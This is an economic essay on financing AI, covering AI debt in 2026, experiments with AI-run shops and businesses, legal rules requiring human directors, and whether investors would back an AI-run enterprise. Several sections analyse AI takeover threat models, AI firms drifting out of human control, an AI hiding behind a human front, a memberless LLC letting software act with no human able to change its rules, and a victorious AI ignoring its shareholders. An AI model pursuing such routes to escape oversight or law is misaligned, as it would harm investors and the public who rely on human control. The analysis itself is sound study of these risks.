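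America's long-distance fibre stayed in the ground, but by common estimates less than 5% of it was in use in 2002, partly because better equipment let each strand carry far more data. Global Crossing, whose cables linked several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, creditors received the rest, and the old shareholders got nothing. With most of its debt gone, the company could charge low prices and survive. In 2011 the American network company Level 3 bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its remaining debt.

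Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did. Its lease guarantees and its promises to rent unsold capacity total about $145 billion, or roughly 40% of annual revenue at its recent rate. But it could cover all of that with less than eight months of operating profit, while Lucent's promises were several times its annual profit. AI chips are also scarce and in use, unlike the dark fibre of 2002. Several of Nvidia's customers are less secure, though, because they spend far more than they earn, as Winstar did.

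### AI debt in 2026

Stefan Hepp writes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that the five largest hyperscalers issued about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. The Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An estimate that includes other AI borrowers puts 2026 issuance at $599 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), which also cites a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion.

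Companies keep some of this borrowing off their own accounts. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows to build a data centre or buy chips, leases them to the AI company, and repays the loan from the rent. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, in the BIS's quarterly review for March 2026, calls this "shadow borrowing". *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that by October a rising share of AI construction relied on long-term debt and such arrangements. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

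Lenders have become choosier about hyperscalers' bonds. Ma reports that investors ordered nearly $5 of these bonds for every dollar offered in February 2026, but less than $2 by July. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found in September that buyers were still bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms. But this caution adds little to strong borrowers' costs. In July, Amazon had to offer about 0.2 percentage points of extra interest on its longest bonds, or $2 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed.

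CoreWeave, an AI cloud company with $35.6 billion of debt, is at much greater risk. Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026) reports that the yield later passed 16%, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. That agreement was worth $6.3 billion when signed, less than a fifth of CoreWeave's debt.

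A fall in the price of CoreWeave's existing bonds raises its interest costs only when it next borrows. At 16%, each new $1 billion would cost about $63 million a year more than in June. Minevich also cites a Reuters figure of a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. Estimates like this usually come from the price of default insurance and tend to be too high, because insurers charge extra for risk. Sentiment can also reverse quickly. Earlier in 2026 a data-centre project for CoreWeave borrowed at 7%, down from 10% six months before, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave's borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

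In its annual report in June, the BIS compared the AI boom with those in canals, railways and the internet, which ended in recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS also used a model of contests to show how competing companies can together invest more than the market is worth. In the simplest contest, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, which is the case *a* = 1 in the model of belief and capital. Four equal companies competing for a market worth $100 billion would each spend $18.75 billion, or $75 billion in total. If the market turns out to be worth only $60 billion, they lose $15 billion between them, even though one of them wins the market.

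The BIS warned that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing", and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. It added that a repricing of risk, whether from an AI bust or higher interest rates, could disrupt credit markets as much as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

Aldasoro and colleagues called the danger moderate in January, pointing out that spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had more than $200 billion of loans to AI companies, but these made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. When earlier investment booms ended, growth slowed by just over one percentage point on average.

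Aldasoro and colleagues were more troubled that these funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while shareholders expected extraordinary profits. They suspected that either the lenders or the shareholders were wrong. But both could be right. A company with a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $1 billion is worth almost $11 billion to its owners, but anyone who lends it $2 billion will probably lose money.

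Hepp estimates that a severe fall could wipe $10 trillion to $14 trillion off AI-related shares but cause only $60 billion to $140 billion of losses on loans. Most of the loan losses would fall first on private credit funds, and then on the pension plans and endowments behind them. Banks, whose losses spread the crisis in 2008, mostly hold safer claims. Hepp and the BIS disagree less than it seems, because Hepp's estimate covers only AI-related credit, while the BIS was considering a fall in credit markets generally at a time of high public debt.

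Markets had a partial test in November, when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week. The effects on other markets were limited and British finance proved resilient, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), though the report still described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". That same week, Anthropic, the expected winner, raised $79 billion by selling shares while investors were abandoning some other AI companies. This suggests that a general fall in confidence can widen a favourite's lead if the fall isn't too severe.

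### Who keeps the assets

Shareholders who lose faith in a company can sell their shares to somebody else, but they can't recover money the company has already spent. Before collapsing in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion to raise cash for its creditors, and Anthropic didn't have to repay anything.

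A company that can't repay its lenders may end up in bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, creditors must stop seizing its property while a court supervises a reorganisation. The existing managers usually stay in charge, but they need the court's permission for major decisions, and a judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement. Lenders with collateral have the first claim on its value. Other creditors come next, and shareholders get whatever is left, which is often nothing. The company may auction its assets, or creditors may accept new shares instead of repayment and become the owners, as some did at Global Crossing.

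The chips may not belong to the company. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. According to Chicago Booth, Apollo's financing arm owns the vehicle, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle could sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover a shortfall, so the lenders with the safest claims are relying mainly on Broadcom. But the chips would sell for the least if several AI companies failed together, which would also hurt Broadcom's business.

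Much of what an AI bust left behind would age faster than fibre. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre. Faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years, but the old chips still work, and a buyer who gets them cheaply can rent them out at a profit. The buildings and power connections last much longer.

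Knowledge can also outlive the company that paid for it. After Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, a group including Apple and Microsoft bought its patents for $4.5 billion, and the money went to its creditors. A court can sell a trained model in the same way, but because the model is a file, the buyer gets exclusive use only if nobody else has kept a copy. Staff are free to take their skills to another employer.

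These differences would matter to an AI-run enterprise, a business whose main decisions are made by an AI system. If it sold $10 billion of shares and spent the money on chips and training, disillusioned shareholders could replace its directors if their shares carried enough votes, but they couldn't take back the $10 billion. If it borrowed the money for three years, its lenders would decide at the end of that time whether it could carry on. If it leased the chips, it could lose them after a few missed payments. Even an enterprise with no debt would have to keep paying for electricity and repairs, so without customers it would last only as long as its cash.

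## Businesses run by AI and the people who have funded them

No AI yet runs a business close to that scale, but investors have funded smaller ventures whose founders say an AI runs them or soon will. These ventures differ in who makes the decisions and in how much the backers know about who does.

In an openly AI-run business, everyone knows an AI chooses what to sell, whom to hire and what to charge. In a human-led firm that relies on AI, software does most of the work and makes many of the decisions, but people set the direction and can overrule the software. Under hidden AI control, backers think a person is in charge, but that person only passes on an AI's decisions. Almost all the money so far has gone to human-led firms. Most openly AI-run businesses have been experiments, and most have lost money.

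### Shops, a café and 15 websites

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps), has organised most of these experiments. In mid-2025 it worked with Anthropic to put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. The agents planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

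AI agents have improved at the simplest jobs. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, claimed about the vending machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also reports that he thinks agents do better at simpler operations. An office vending machine is simple to run because it has few products and its customers are already in the building.

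Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with an AI manager, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, since the model loses track of old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can consider at one time.

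Those first weeks included one-off setup costs, so they were a poor guide to how the café would do. Later, in November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 to run it. About five months after the shop opened, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the rest would last until about spring 2027. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it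 up.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

These losses don't prove that a person would have done better. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs ran no human-managed shop for comparison. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs says that the San Francisco shop isn't a commercial venture and that the company wants to find out how such agents fail.

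In late November 2026, Andon Labs ran a more systematic test with three of the newest models. Each model started five online businesses it had devised, each with $1,000 and a bank account. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

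| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and turned away customers it could have served. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. Claude sold $698 of goods, mainly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more than that on finding buyers. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run site. At 4%, its five businesses would have taken about $1,640 and lost around $70 in total instead of $1,013, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. So the businesses weren't hopeless, although these losses leave out the cost of running the models. They also had only 77 hours, which is very little time for a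 new website to find customers.

Agents have done much better in simulations. IntuitionLabs reports that in an early simulated vending business, leading 2025 models earned thousands of dollars on average, while a human earned $844. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. But the simulated machine comes with customers, and attracting customers has been the hardest part for Luna, Mona and the 15 websites.

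### The Truth Terminal

One AI received money before it had a business. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a language model partly on strange conversations between copies of Claude and let it post on the social network X as Truth Terminal. It wrote about an invented religion based on an obscene internet picture, and about wanting money and its own hardware. That July the venture investor Marc Andreessen sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

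In October somebody unconnected with Ayrey created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, after the religion, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Its followers bid up the price, and by mid-November all the tokens together were worth more than $1 billion. People had also sent tokens to Truth Terminal's digital wallet, and the price rise made the wallet worth over $1 million. This was a small reflexive loop, since attention to the AI raised the token's price, and the higher price made the AI richer and more famous. But the token had no earnings that this fame could increase.

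By late 2025 GOAT had lost well over 90% of its peak value. Andreessen's gift of Bitcoin would have held its value better if nobody had spent it, because one bitcoin cost roughly $60,000 both when he made the gift and in February 2026.

Truth Terminal was less independent than headlines about an AI millionaire implied. Ayrey screened its posts and controlled access to the wallet. He later planned for a non-profit to hold Truth Terminal's assets until the law allows an AI to own them. Andreessen received no shares or promise of repayment, and GOAT's buyers had no right to anything Truth Terminal might earn.

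### Startups that sell automation

Professional investors have put much larger sums into companies that sell AI management to others. The best known is Polsia, whose founder, Ben Cera, announced in May 2026 that it had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation. Customers pay $50 a month for an AI that builds and runs an online business, and Polsia takes 20% of that business's revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*.

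Cera presented the fundraising, whose investors included Sound Ventures and True Ventures, as proof that the product works. In the LinkedIn post reported in Chowdhry's *Polsia*, he wrote that the AI had managed the documents, briefed investors and answered their detailed questions, and that "I joined the final calls." Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) attributes a stronger claim to him, that he "just showed up for signatures". The account of what the AI did comes from Cera, who has an obvious interest in promoting it.

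Even by his own account, Cera remains in charge of Polsia and is its only staff member. He makes the decisions that need the most context, looks after relationships and gives customers his phone number, according to GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation*. The openly AI-run businesses are the ones Polsia's customers start.

The businesses created on Polsia seem to earn very little. The anonymous and openly hostile *$30M for AISLOP* ("AISLOP" is Polsia spelled backwards) analysed figures that Polsia published about itself in May 2026. Of the 118,683 businesses created on the platform, 7,437 were active. Polsia's revenue was running at $9.7 million a year, but only $4.6 million of that came from subscriptions, and $1.9 million was money from customers that Polsia passed on to pay for their advertising. Payments connected with customers' businesses came to about $360,000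 a year. If that figure counts only Polsia's 20% share of those payments, the average active business was taking in about $240 a year.

Polsia was also spending $7,344 a day on AI, or about a dollar for each active business. That pays for little management, which may help explain why so few of the businesses sell anything.

The critique goes too far in concluding that Polsia has practically no lasting revenue. It reports that about 48% of paying customers leave each month and calculates that almost none would remain after a year. But the customers most likely to leave usually do so early, so the rate tends to fall among those who stay, and new customers also arrive. The simpler worry is that investors paid about 26 times Polsia's total annual revenue, or 54 times its subscription revenue, for a business that loses customers this fast.

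Lyzr, an Indian company that sells AI agents to large businesses, made a similar pitch. It said its Agent Sam had answered questions from more than 130 investors and helped draft dozens of investment memos for a $100 million round at a valuation of about $500 million. Dina (2026), in *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, reported on 9 July that the round was on track but hadn't closed. In a smaller round the year before, the agent handled early questions before humans took over.

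Neither case shows that an AI can persuade investors where a person couldn't. Investors knew the agent was the product, so dealing with it let them try the product. They also knew a human founder would sign the contract and be accountable for the company afterwards.

Naïve, based in Palo Alto, sells the tools an agent needs to set up and run a company, such as bank payments, phone numbers and incorporation papers. It raised $28.5 million in August 2026 in a round led by Nexus Venture Partners. SiliconANGLE's *Naïve bags $28.5M in funding* (2026) reports that the owner must still pass the identity checks and make the payments in person. Customers can also set a budget for their agents and choose which actions need a human's approval. An older startup, the General Intelligence Company, raised $8.7 million in a round led by Union Square Ventures and aimed to demonstrate by 2026 a software company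 run entirely by agents (Bowden, 2025, *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*).

Skyfall AI plans something closer to a proper trial. In July 2026 it said that it wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, support and finance step by step. It hopes to double the business's revenue in six months. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that the AI has so far practised on the theme-park game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Because the business would already have customers, the AI would not have to build a customer base, which Luna and Mona failed to do. Doubling revenue would be weak evidence of good management, because a manager can do it at a loss by spending enough on advertising.

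Anthropic, a human-led firm on a different scale, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is hardly independent, but even half that figure would be a large change in six months. Research is only part of running a company, and Anthropic's human directors and managers still decide how much compute to order and when to sell shares. As Claude's part in such decisions grows, Anthropic could become an AI-run enterprise with no clear date when control passed to AI, and its shareholders would still own the same shares.

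### When backers don't know

An AI could already run much of a business by writing the emails and choosing the strategy while a person acted as its front, signing documents and attending meetings. No well-documented case is known, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the people involved would be trying to hide it.

The known deceptions exaggerate AI's role in a business rather than hide it. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did so by hand. Founders have reason to exaggerate AI's role while investors pay extra for it. They would have reason to hide it only if investors, banks or customers refused to deal with a business that an AI controlled.

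Lying to investors about who runs a company would normally be fraud under American law if a reasonable investor would care. Staying silent is less clearly fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an omission breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes some other statement misleading. A founder who falsely tells investors "I make all the major decisions" is at greater legal risk than one who never mentions the subject. Investors can protect themselves by asking who runs the company and having the answer written into the contract.

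### Where the law requires a human

The AI Luna does not legally own Andon Market, although it told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Software can't hold property or make a contract in its own name in the United States, so Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and Andon Labs employs the clerks.

A corporation can do both, but people have to direct it. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. A British company can have other companies as directors, but at least one director must be human. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have also had to prove their identity to the companies register.

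Selling shares to the general public requires more people. An American company must first register the sale, and its chief executive, finance and accounting chiefs, and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. Investors can sue the signers if the statement is seriously misleading. Startups such as Polsia usually avoid this requirement by selling shares privately to funds and wealthy individuals, so it matters most when a company goes public, as Anthropic did.

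None of these rules restricts where a director's ideas come from. Suppose an AI proposes 40 decisions a day and the company's only director approves them all in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each. Formally, a human is directing the company. Under Delaware law, directors have a duty to inform themselves and supervise the business, so shareholders could sue this one for neglect. But Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable information. A company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for deliberately ignoring their duties. The director would be most at risk if they ignored clear warnings that the AI was breaking the law or losing the company's money.

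### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software may not need a human director. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. An LLC doesn't need a board, and its members can write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
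3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software still isn't a legal person, but the LLC is. The LLC can hold a bank account, rent a data centre and sue a supplier. Its rules require it to do what the software chooses, and no human still has the power to change them.

An obvious objection to an LLC without members is that, under the model law many American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can override most rules in LLC law, and that the model law doesn't list this rule among the exceptions. He also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member although no human owns either.

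Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, thought Bayern's reasoning strained the statutes, because the people who wrote them clearly expected a company to have members or to close down. Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in bankruptcy law, accepted the reasoning and was alarmed by it. LoPucki argued that criminals would find such companies particularly useful because there would be nobody to imprison. States also compete for the fees that companies pay to register, so they would be slow to close this gap in the law.

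A court would probably side with Scherer. A judge can find reasons to dissolve an ownerless company run by software, and few judges would want to be the first to approve one. But someone has to bring a case first, and a company that pays its bills and taxes may never give anyone a reason to do so.

Bayern's LLC would have trouble raising money from shareholders, because anyone who bought an ordinary ownership stake would become a member with some say in how it was run. Outsiders who wanted to leave the software in control could lend the LLC money or sign a contract for part of its profits. If it failed to pay, they could still sue it and have a court seize its property. But they would have no vote, so they couldn't replace software that was honest but bad at business.

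### What the owners have to disclose

American law has become less useful for finding out who owns or controls a private company. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have made tens of millions of companies report this to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

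Even the original rule wouldn't have revealed that an AI was in charge. It required a company to report every individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it, and software isn't an individual. A person fronting for the AI could have given a real name and address without lying.

When a company opens an account, an American bank still has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. This is why Naïve's customers have to pass the identity checks themselves. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it publicly. That disclosure would also name a human, but none of these rules requires anyone to disclose who or what advises that person.

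### What the backers bought

| Backer | Money | What the backer received |
|---|---|---|
| Polsia's investors | $30 million | Shares in a company with a human founder |
| Naïve's investors | $28.5 million | Shares in a company with human managers |
| Andon Labs, for Luna's shop | $100,000 | The whole shop, and its losses |
| Marc Andreessen | $50,000 | Nothing, because it was a gift |
| Buyers of GOAT | Whatever they paid for the tokens | Tokens they could resell |

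The professional investors bought an ordinary enforceable claim on a firm that humans own. If Polsia's $250 million valuation included the new money, their $30 million bought 12% of the company. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before the founder receives anything. On those terms, if another company bought Polsia for $40 million, the investors would take $30 million and leave $10 million for everybody else. If Cera refused to pay them, they could go to court, even if the AI had written every email in the negotiations, because the company made the contract and a human signed for it.

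They were betting mainly that many people would pay for AI management, which could happen even if few of the managed businesses succeed. Andon Labs bears Luna's losses directly, but it is paying for research and publicity.

Buyers of the GOAT token came closest to backing an AI in the expectation that it would become more powerful and popular. The token gave them no claim on anything, so when its price fell, they had no company to sell and could not sue anyone for the AI's earnings.

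## Would investors back an AI because its dominance seemed assured?

An AI-run enterprise that hoped to dominate an industry would need far more money than Truth Terminal received, and it would have to raise it from people who expect to get it back. Whether they would provide it depends on the kind of dominance they foresee. If the enterprise only captured a market, as Google did in web search, courts could still enforce shareholders' rights, and investors would probably treat it like any other perceived winner. But if it grew so powerful that no court or government could make it pay, shareholders would have to rely on its goodwill, though some investors might still help to fund it.

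### Why each backer might join

An investor who fears an AI takeover can still gain by helping to fund one. Suppose 10,000 people are each considering investing $1 million in an AI-run enterprise, which has a 90% chance of taking over if they all invest and a 40% chance if none do. Each expects to make $100,000 by selling the shares in time, but a takeover would cost each of them $2 million in lost salary and property.

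Each person gains $100,000 by investing. Their money also raises the chance of a takeover by 0.005 percentage points, which costs them $100 on average, so each is better off investing whatever the others do. But if all 10,000 invest, the chance rises by 50 percentage points, and each loses $1 million on average in exchange for the $100,000 gain.

This reasoning fits a public share sale better than a private funding round. A fund that put up half the money would by itself raise the chance of a takeover by 25 percentage points. If a takeover would cost the fund twice its stake, its expected loss would be five times its expected gain, so it should decline to invest.

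Backers can also plan to sell before a takeover, much as hedge funds held internet shares they thought overpriced and planned to sell before prices fell. Suppliers need even less trust if they are paid in advance. A chip maker that receives $100 million before it ships anything doesn't have to care whether its customer will obey a court in five years. But the customer has to get the money from somebody, so payment in advance moves the problem of trust to the investors.

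Other people might buy the shares because they are afraid of AI. If AI makes a lawyer's skills worthless, shares in the company responsible could replace part of the lost salary. Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, explains part of the high price of AI shares this way. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.)

In the model, AI productivity has a small chance of jumping each year. A jump raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay best when households most need the money, so households will pay extra for them.

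| Yearly chance of a jump | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of yearly dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The insurance is only partial, because founders and early backers own much of the AI capital and households can't buy it. Real AI shares may also be expensive simply because investors expect their earnings to grow, so high prices are weak evidence that people are insuring themselves. More importantly, AI shares in the model stop paying only if humanity dies out. Chen doesn't consider a winner that leaves people alive but ignores its shareholders.

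### Firms that drift out of human control

An AI could also gain control of much of the economy without anyone deciding to back it. Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in mining, construction and manufacturing, trade mainly with one another until they can operate without anyone else. People enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time they realise that the firms are pursuing goals of their own, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water and air that humans need.

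In a faster version, programs earn commissions by negotiating deals, rent computing capacity from human companies and make money on the stock market. One of them buys controlling shares in large property companies. It pays for everything, so sellers don't need to trust it.

Outside investors hardly appear in these stories, because the firms already have owners and customers. The stories assume that automated firms outcompete those that keep people in charge, that nobody organises a halt in time, and that the firms' goals come to differ from their owners'. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a firm pushed by competition to produce efficiently can still hand its profits to its shareholders.

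Paying them wouldn't necessarily put a firm at much of a disadvantage. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A firm that reinvests everything grows by 20% a year, and one that pays out a twentieth of its profit grows by 19%. After 50 years, the firm that pays out would still be about two-thirds as big as the other. So the production web needs something besides competition, such as software whose real goals nobody checked, or owners who gave up so much oversight for speed that they could no longer correct it.

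In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give investors a larger role. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They argue that this gives investors "powerful incentives" to move capital towards AI-driven firms. Those firms also avoid many of the costs of employing people, such as payroll taxes and compliance with safety rules.

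They also describe a self-fulfilling expectation. Suppose fewer students study accounting because they expect AI to take it over. Ten years later, firms can't find enough accountants and have to use AI, even for work that people would have done better. The students' expectation has helped AI take over accounting, and the money that might have trained them has gone into AI.

In the milder of their two outcomes, human wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but people may still prosper from owning capital or from government payments. Shareholders do well but have less and less say in decisions. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A shareholder could then receive a tenfold return and still be poorer if land and electricity had become twenty times as expensive.

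This argument assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that close human oversight will cost firms too much. It also assumes that governments and markets serve people mainly because they need people's labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. A funding crash like the telecommunications bust could interrupt that improvement, though perhaps only until other firms bought the failed firms' assets cheaply.

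### What a stake is worth if the winner can ignore it

Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues ask what an investor should pay for a share in a firm that might escape the law. Suppose an AI-run enterprise has a 90% chance of victory. If it wins and honours its shares, an investor's $1 becomes $10. If it wins and ignores them, the investor gets nothing. If it loses, creditors and shareholders divide what is left, and the investor recovers 20 cents. Let h be the chance that a victorious enterprise honours its shares. On average, the $1 stake is then worth

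0.9 × h × $10 + 0.1 × $0.20 = $9h + $0.02.

| Chance that the winner honours its shares | Value of the $1 stake if victory is 90% likely | Value if victory is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.11 | $0.10 |
| 5% | $0.47 | $0.50 |
| 11% | $1.01 | $1.10 |
| 50% | $4.52 | $5.00 |
| 100% | $9.02 | $10.00 |

If investors have a 5% chance of being paid after the enterprise wins, they lose more than half their money on average. They need a chance of about 11% to break even. Growing confidence in victory hardly helps. At a 5% chance of payment, raising the odds of victory from 90% to certainty adds only 3 cents per dollar invested. If the chance of payment is below 2%, investors would do better if the enterprise lost.

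A tenfold return is also a generous assumption for a near-certain winner. When most investors agree that an enterprise will win, they bid up its shares until little profit remains. So the more certain its dominance seems, the more confident investors must be that it will honour its shares. If victory only doubled their money, breaking even would require a 54% chance that the winner does so.

The insurance motive weakens in the same way. Take Chen's model with a 1% yearly chance of a jump in AI productivity, and suppose that AI shares kept paying dividends after only one jump in twenty, while households still lost 25% of their consumption. Chen's equations then imply that AI shares would sell for about 9 times their dividends instead of 26.5, and that other shares would be better insurance, selling for 13.3 times theirs.

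Planning to sell early doesn't obviously solve the problem. Suppose everyone knows that the contest will end on 1 January and thinks there is a 5% chance that the winner will honour its shares. Nobody will pay more than 47 cents for the stake on 31 December, so nobody will pay more than that on any earlier day either. An investor who paid $1 hoping to sell for $1.10 won't find a buyer at that price.

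The reasoning fails if investors disagree or don't know the final day. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% would value the stake at $1.82, so a sceptic could buy at $1 and sell to that optimist. An AI's power would probably grow gradually, without an announced final day, so each investor could hope to sell before the others, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

Investors can also make short loans, so they can demand repayment while courts can still enforce it. Suppose the enterprise has a 10% chance each year of escaping the law and repaying nothing. A bank that can safely earn 5% elsewhere would have to charge about 17% for a one-year loan. That rate is high, but CoreWeave's bonds have yielded nearly as much. Shareholders in a growing company usually wait much longer for their money, so they would bear most of the risk that the enterprise escapes the law. The enterprise, meanwhile, would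 risk being unable to refinance each time its loans fell due.

### Lending to a king

People have lent to borrowers whom no court could force to repay. One was Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598 and stopped payments to his bankers four times. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 contracts between the crown and its bankers from 1566 to 1600 to find out why anyone still lent to him.

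Philip's lenders lost less than his reputation suggests. They lost an average of 38% of what he owed them after the payment stop of 1575, and about 20% after the stop of 1596. He could borrow again within a year or two of each default, according to Drelichman. The same families kept lending to him.

Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial defaults, serial profits*, found that the loans were also profitable overall, even on pessimistic assumptions. In a simplified example, a banker who earned 10 ducats a year on a loan of 100 for twenty years, then lost 38 in the next, would have made 162 ducats. The same 100 ducats in Philip's safer long-term bonds, which usually paid about 7%, would have earned 150 over those 21 years.

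Philip settled with his bankers because he needed them. He was at war for almost his entire reign, and his income was erratic. American silver provided 40% of it in some years, but almost none arrived in others. Genoese families made about two-thirds of the short-term loans. They often lent together and held collateral for one another, so a family that made a private deal with the king risked losing money to the rest.

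Bankers outside the group had another reason to refuse. Philip had exempted the Fugger family of Augsburg from the 1575 payment stop, and the family's agent in Spain proposed a new loan. Hans Fugger wrote to his brother in 1576 that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then stop paying them too. His fear was reasonable, because Philip needed more than the Fuggers could lend. He would eventually have to settle with the Genoese, and could then default on the Fuggers. Economists call it "cheating the cheater" when a borrower defaults on a lender who broke the other lenders' boycott.

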